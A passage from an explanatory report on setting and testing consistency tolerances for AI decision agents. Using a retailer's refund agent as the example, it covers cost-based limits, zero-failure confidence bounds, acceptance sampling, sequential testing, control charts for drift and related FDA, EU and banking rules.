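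Both studies used harder questions than extracting a line from an invoice, and agents may share fewer errors on simple actions. Patel and colleagues acknowledge that voting cannot correct a bias that all the agents share, and recommend varying the models and prompts. Varying the prompts alone may not be enough. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026) gave each attempt at a competition mathematics problem a different reasoning strategy, but this did not solve the problem of shared errors.

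A split vote can still be useful as a warning. In one of Patel and colleagues' examples, five agents split 3–2 on whether a security report was "critical" or "high". Four more agents settled the vote in favour of "critical", but the disagreement also prompted a person to review the report. A company could likewise have a person review refund decisions on which its agents disagree. Unanimous decisions can also be wrong. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, when all nine judges agreed, they were wrong about 9% of the time.

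## Setting a tolerance and testing an agent against it

A company can set its own tolerance based on what it costs when two customers with the same complaint get different decisions, then choose a test large enough to check whether the agent meets it. Factory limits, such as 30% for a gauge or 1.33 for Cpk, come from experience with manufactured parts and don't account for that cost.

### Pricing an inconsistent decision

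A company can start by listing the decisions its agent makes and how hard each one is to undo. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) sorts agents' actions into 12 classes on this basis. Drafting a text for a person is fully reversible, notifying a customer is hard to reverse, and moving funds is irreversible. Human review also matters because, as Rabanser and colleagues point out, an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant but unacceptable when nobody checks its work.

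Suppose the retailer's agent decides 100,000 refund requests a year without human approval, and a typical refund is $60. The retailer estimates these costs:

- Paying a refund that the policy forbids costs $60.
- Refusing a refund that the customer deserves costs $40. Staff time to handle the complaint is $15, and a one-in-ten chance of losing a customer worth $250 is another $25.
- Having a person decide a request costs $3 more than using the agent.

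To be cautious, the retailer charges $60 for any wrong decision.

If an agent's more common decision on a case is right, its less common one is an error. The probability of the less common decision is the minority share, *m*. The pair disagreement rate for the case is 2*m*(1 − *m*), which is always between *m* and 2*m*. Averaged over all cases, the error rate from inconsistency is therefore between half and all of the pair disagreement rate.

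Inconsistency that cost $3 per request would cancel the agent's saving. Suppose the retailer is willing to give up $1.20 of that saving per request, or $120,000 a year. A safe limit on average pair disagreement is then $1.20 / $60 = 2%. At the retailer's prices, GPT-4o-mini's 3.8% disagreement in Priest's experiment would cost between $1.14 and $2.28 per request, so the agent would fail this limit even though its true cost might be below $1.20. With enough runs per case to estimate each minority share, an evaluator could estimate the cost as a single figure instead of a range.

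A low average can hide very unstable cases. If the agent's decision is a coin toss on 4% of requests and never varies on the rest, average disagreement is 2%, but chance decides the outcome for 4,000 customers a year. The retailer therefore needs a separate limit for the worst single case. Leaving a case with the agent costs an average of $60 × *m*, where *m* is the minority share, and giving it to a person costs $3, so a person is cheaper when *m* is above 3 / 60 = 5%.

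The same two divisions give limits for the agent's other decisions.

| Decision | Cost of a wrong decision | Limit on average pair disagreement | Limit on any case's minority share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which queue a request joins | $2 | None needed | None needed |
| Refund of about $60 | $60 | 2% | 5% |
| Refund of about $600 | $600 | 0.2% | 0.5% |
| Closing an account for suspected fraud | $1,500 | 0.08% | 0.2% |

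Choosing a queue needs no limit because the calculated limit of 60% is above 50%, the most that disagreement on a yes-or-no choice can reach. For the two most expensive decisions, the limits are so tight that paying a person $3 to decide each case will often be cheaper than proving that the agent meets them.

These limits assume that the person always decides correctly. If people also make mistakes, the break-even minority share is higher. On the other hand, the prices leave out unfairness, so a company may want a tighter limit than its direct costs justify. Rabanser and colleagues imagine an airline's agent that approves the same refund request three times out of five, and they warn of reputational damage and possible legal liability when customers in identical circumstances get different answers.

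### Forbidden actions

Some actions, such as sending a refund to a card that didn't pay for the order, should have a tolerance of zero. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score because an average would hide an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes catastrophic harm the other 1%. Hsu and colleagues similarly refuse to approve an agent that fails a safety minimum, however good its average performance is.

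Testing alone can't establish that a forbidden action is rare enough. Suppose the retailer wanted a defect rate of 32 per million, which matches a Cpk of 1.33. Showing this with 95% confidence takes about 94,000 independent trials with no failures, or about 148,000 if one failure occurs. Even an agent that met the target exactly would make about three forbidden payments a year.

The retailer can avoid most of this testing by removing the agent's ability to take the action. The payment program can refuse any refund that is larger than the order or goes to a card other than the original. The evaluator then has to test the payment program, which is much simpler than the agent. Hsu and colleagues also count the attempts that the software blocks, because frequent attempts would be a warning about the agent even if no money moved.

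### What a test without failures shows

Suppose an evaluator tests *n* independent cases and finds none that change. If the true share of unstable cases is *u*, the chance of this result is (1 − *u*)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of *u* that makes this chance 5%:

upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

| Trials without a failure | 95% upper limit |
|---|---|
| 70 | 4.2% |
| 149 | 2.0% |
| 299 | 1.0% |
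| 1,497 | 0.2% |
| About 94,000 | 32 per million |

Suzuki applied this calculation to the four commercial deployments that changed no labels on 70 cases in one day. Up to 4.2% of similar cases could still change within five runs. The 70 cases cover 49 pairs of device and requirement, and if only the pairs count as independent, the limit is 5.9%.

Running the same case again doesn't increase the number of cases tested. A retailer that runs 100 requests 940 times each has 94,000 runs, but it learns almost nothing about the requests it left out.

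An unstable case is more likely to look stable when it is run only a few times. The next table shows the chance that every run on a case gives the same decision.

| Minority share | 5 runs | 10 runs | 30 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 6% | 0.2% | Almost 0% |
| 20% | 33% | 11% | 0.1% |
| 10% | 59% | 35% | 4% |
| 5% | 77% | 60% | 21% |
| 1% | 95% | 90% | 74% |

The evaluator needs 59 identical decisions in a row to show with 95% confidence that one case meets the 5% limit. Running a case that many times is practical for a few important cases but not for every kind of complaint.

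A more realistic goal is to show that few cases are badly unstable. For example, the evaluator might want evidence that no more than 1% of requests have a minority share of 10% or higher. If all runs of each case agree, this takes 312 cases with 30 runs each or 731 cases with five runs each. The five-run design needs 3,655 runs in total instead of 9,360. But it can't distinguish a case that varies 10% of the time from one that varies 2% of the time, so it suits an agent that rarely changes its decision.

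New customers will still bring cases that the tests didn't include. To apply the worst-case limit to these, the retailer can run the agent twice on each request and send the request to a person if the decisions differ. If the runs are independent and the minority share is 10%, the chance that a wrong decision goes unreviewed falls from 10% to 1%. The share of requests sent to a person equals the pair disagreement rate, so a rate of 2% adds an average staff cost of six cents per request. The check is weaker when the agent is equally likely to make either decision, because both runs will then be wrong a quarter of the time.

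### Acceptance sampling

Factories use acceptance sampling to decide whether to accept a batch of parts after inspecting some of them. A sampling plan sets how many parts to inspect and the maximum number of defects to allow. An evaluator can test an agent the same way by drawing cases at random from the real workload, running the agent twice on each, and counting a case as a defect if the two decisions differ.

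The two runs should differ in whatever the tolerance covers. If the tolerance covers customers who describe the same facts in different words, the second run should use a paraphrase of the first run's input. Otherwise a deterministic agent would pass every time, even if its decisions depended heavily on wording.

All four plans below give an agent with 2% disagreement only a 5% chance of passing.

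| Cases | Disagreements allowed | Chance of passing at 0.5% disagreement | Chance of passing at 1% disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 149 | 0 | 47% | 22% |
| 236 | 1 | 67% | 32% |
| 313 | 2 | 79% | 39% |
| 386 | 3 | 87% | 46% |

The smallest plan takes the least testing but fails more than half of the agents whose variation is a quarter of the limit. A larger plan fails fewer good agents, although an agent at 1% would still fail more than half the time with 386 cases. A developer who wants an agent to pass reliably therefore has to aim for variation well below the limit.

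The 5% risk is a borrowed threshold. Under the cost rule that Jiang and Yang apply to Cpk, it is appropriate when a mistaken approval costs 19 times as much as a mistaken rejection. If a mistaken approval costs only four times as much, the acceptable risk is 20%, and a test that allows no disagreements would need about 80 cases instead of 149. This translation is rough because their rule concerns the probability that the process is bad given the results, while a sampling plan controls the probability that a bad process passes.

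The evaluator must choose the plan before seeing any results. An agent with 2% disagreement has a 5% chance of passing one test, but a 23% chance of passing at least once in five attempts if the developer can retest it with fresh cases.

#### Stopping early

Sequential testing lets the evaluator check the result after every case without increasing the risk of a wrong verdict. The statistician Abraham Wald developed the standard method in the 1940s. It keeps a running score of how much better the results fit a bad agent than a good one.

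Suppose a bad agent has a 2% disagreement rate and a good one has a 0.5% rate. The score starts at zero. Each disagreement adds 1.386, the natural logarithm of 2% / 0.5%. Each agreement subtracts 0.015, the size of the natural logarithm of 98% / 99.5%, which is negative. The agent being tested passes when the score reaches −2.89 and fails when it reaches 2.25. These limits keep the chance of passing the bad agent at about 5% and the chance of failing the good one below about 10%.

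The agent passes after 191 cases with no disagreement, 283 with one, or 375 with two. It fails if two of the first 36 cases or three of the first 128 produce disagreements. On average, the test ends after roughly 300 cases for the good agent and 190 for the bad one, while a fixed-size test with similar risks needs 456.

### Retesting after a change

A passed test applies to the configuration tested. Hsu and colleagues tie each result to a deployment, which includes the model version, surrounding software, tools, access rights and hosting platform. They distinguish between changes that cancel the result, changes that require a partial retest and changes that don't matter. The result would normally be cancelled by a new kind of action with more serious consequences, the removal of a critical control, or a new model that could alter the tested behaviour. It also expires after a fixed period.

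Seemingly minor server settings can change an agent's labels. Suzuki kept the same hardware and left batch invariance on, but lowered the amount of text that the server could process at once. When eight assessments ran at the same time, six of the 776 labels changed in one run and eight in another, but none changed when the assessments ran one at a time. Suzuki therefore recommends recording the route, the server settings and the type of hardware along with the model's name. Customers of a hosted model can't see most of these settings, so they also need to retest on a schedule.

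A retest should compare old and new decisions case by case. Suppose two runs of the same version disagree on an average of 2% of cases, both before and after a model change, but a run of the old version and a run of the new one disagree on 5%. By the formula for two doctors reading the same ECG, the extra three points come from lasting differences between the versions, equivalent to the new version permanently reversing 3% of decisions. Both versions would pass the 2% limit, even though thousands of customers a year would get a different answer.

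### Control charts for drift

A control chart plots a measurement over time, with limits based on how much it normally varies. For an agent, the evaluator can run a fixed set of cases every day and count the decisions that differ from a stored reference, such as each case's most common decision when the company approved the agent.

Suppose the retailer uses 200 cases, and each has a 1% chance of differing on any day. The daily count averages 2, with a standard deviation of 1.4. Factories usually place the upper limit three standard deviations above the average, which is 6.2 here, so a count of 7 or more triggers an alarm. Chance alone would trigger an alarm about once every 230 days.

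If the provider changes the model and six decisions permanently reverse, the chart has an 86% chance of raising an alarm on the first day. If only two reverse, the chance is about 5% a day, and the alarm will take about three weeks on average. Charting each case separately helps detect small changes like this. If the agent made the same decision on a case for 60 days and then the opposite one for three days in a row, its behavior on that case has almost certainly changed.

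The right limit also depends on how the variation is spread across cases. If four of the 200 cases have a 50% chance of going either way and the others never vary, the average count is still 2, but the standard deviation is only 1. A count of 5 would then prove that another case had changed, even though it falls within the ordinary limit. The evaluator can account for both situations by calculating the variance of the daily count as the number of cases times half their average pair disagreement rate.

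Researchers at Mass General Brigham, a US hospital network, repeatedly ran a GPT-4-based system on the same 72 articles. They found inconsistency between consecutive runs and drift in performance over time. A control chart needs both measurements because its limits for detecting drift come from the ordinary variation between runs. Suzuki saw Gemini 3.8 Flash's labels change only between days, so a single change would have been enough to trigger an alarm.

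A fixed set of cases can detect changes in the agent but not in its workload. If customers start complaining about a new product, the old cases won't include those complaints. Each week, the retailer should therefore also run a small random sample of recent requests through the agent twice and track how often the two decisions differ.

### What proposals and regulations require

Hsu and colleagues' proposal, a working draft from September 2026, comes closest to a tolerance in the sense used here. Their "Agent Reliability Profile" records what a bank's agent may do, how independently it may act, and the evidence that it stays within those bounds. Before testing starts, the test plan sets the minimum acceptable results, the number of runs and how the conditions will vary. The measures include success across runs and consistency across equivalent inputs, and they stay separate so that a good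 score on one cannot hide a failure on another. At the lowest level of assurance, the bank only compiles documents and settings, without running the agent. At the next level the bank tests the agent, and at the highest level an independent assessor tests it.

The proposal addresses a gap in US bank supervision. The guidance on managing model risk that federal banking agencies issued in April 2026 excludes generative and agentic AI.

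US rules on electronic records already require consistency in general terms. eCFR's *Controls for closed systems* requires companies that keep electronic records under Food and Drug Administration (FDA) rules to validate their systems to ensure "accuracy, reliability, consistent intended performance" and the ability to detect invalid or altered records. The rule does not specify a number of runs or a permitted rate of disagreement. Its wording also does not exclude a system whose output text varies, as long as its intended performance is consistent. Suzuki, who argues for fully deterministic systems, agrees that no current rule requires identical output.

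In draft guidance published in January 2025, FDA recommends that manufacturers of medical devices that use AI evaluate repeatability and reproducibility "when feasible, and appropriate", with a study design that depends on the device. It also recommends that they set the criteria for success before the study and justify the sample size. These recommendations are nonbinding, but they describe much of what a tolerance test needs.

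FDA addressed language models more fully in a discussion paper in August 2026. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), a summary by a consultancy that helps companies apply for approval, lists robustness, reliability and reproducibility as one of the paper's ten proposed test areas. This area covers repeated runs, paraphrases and changes in the order of inputs. The paper grades risk by how independently a device acts and how serious the consequences of a wrong output would be, and calls for more evidence as risk rises. FDA's reason for a new approach, quoted by Digital Health Insights, is that methods developed for "software with bounded inputs and fixed outputs" may not suit these devices.

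According to FDA's page about *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, the paper is neither draft nor final guidance and does not communicate regulatory expectations. Japan's medical-device regulator released a draft in September 2026 that, according to Suzuki, also lists reproducibility across repeated runs as a property to evaluate.

FDA also asks whether it should accept more uncertainty before approval in exchange for closer monitoring afterwards. Innolitics strongly supports this and has proposed nightly tests to catch providers that change a model without notice. It has a commercial interest, since lighter requirements before approval would help its clients. The argument for monitoring is still sound for run-to-run variation, because a hosted model can change the day after it passes. Running stored cases every night would detect the change without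 exposing patients to it. But monitoring can't replace the initial test, which provides the baseline for the chart.

European rules on AI in drug manufacturing are moving away from a ban on variable output. Suzuki reports that the group drafting them has since discussed allowing language models under a risk-based approach. The EU AI Act will require high-risk systems to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. This requirement will apply from 2028 to medical devices that an outside body must assess.

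### When a tight tolerance makes decisions worse

A limit on disagreement can reward an agent for making the same mistake every time. Suppose 3% of the retailer's requests lack a receipt, and half of those customers deserve a refund. One version of the agent decides each of these requests correctly 80% of the time, while another refuses them all.

| Agent's behaviour without a receipt | Contribution to average disagreement | Cost of errors per request |
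|---|---|---|
| Right 80% of the time | 0.96% | $0.30 |
| Always refuses | 0% | $0.60 |

The second version disagrees with itself less often but costs twice as much. A developer under pressure to meet a tight limit on disagreement might well choose it. The retailer can prevent this by setting separate limits on wrongful refusals and wrongful payments, which requires a reference decision for each test case. It should also check that the agent still tells different cases apart, which Han's chain of 40 agents failed to do with money-laundering alerts.

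Consistency is also not always desirable. Rabanser and colleagues give the example of a brainstorming tool, which would score well by producing the same ideas every time but would do its job poorly. They add that an agent that can take several routes to a solution may cope better with unexpected obstacles. Even a refund agent can word its apologies to two customers differently, as long as it gives them the same decision, amount and reason. The tolerance should therefore name the fields that must repeat and let the rest vary.

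A tighter tolerance may be the wrong fix for borderline cases. If the policy gives no clear answer, forcing the agent to choose one consistently will hide the ambiguity. Sending the case to a person costs $3, but people may disagree just as often, as the emergency specialists did in the ECG study. When many borderline requests share a feature, such as a missing receipt, the retailer would do better to rewrite the policy and test the agent again.

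Human review also works only if the reviewers pay attention. Hsu and colleagues note that people who supervise a competent automated system tend to become slow and approve by reflex. They suggest measuring how long reviewers take and how often they edit or reject proposals. An evaluator can also plant wrong proposals, block them from taking effect, and count how many the reviewers catch. If reviewers approve nearly everything within seconds, Hsu and colleagues would classify the agent as more autonomous than its settings indicate. The retailer should then hold it to the stricter tolerance for decisions that nobody checks.
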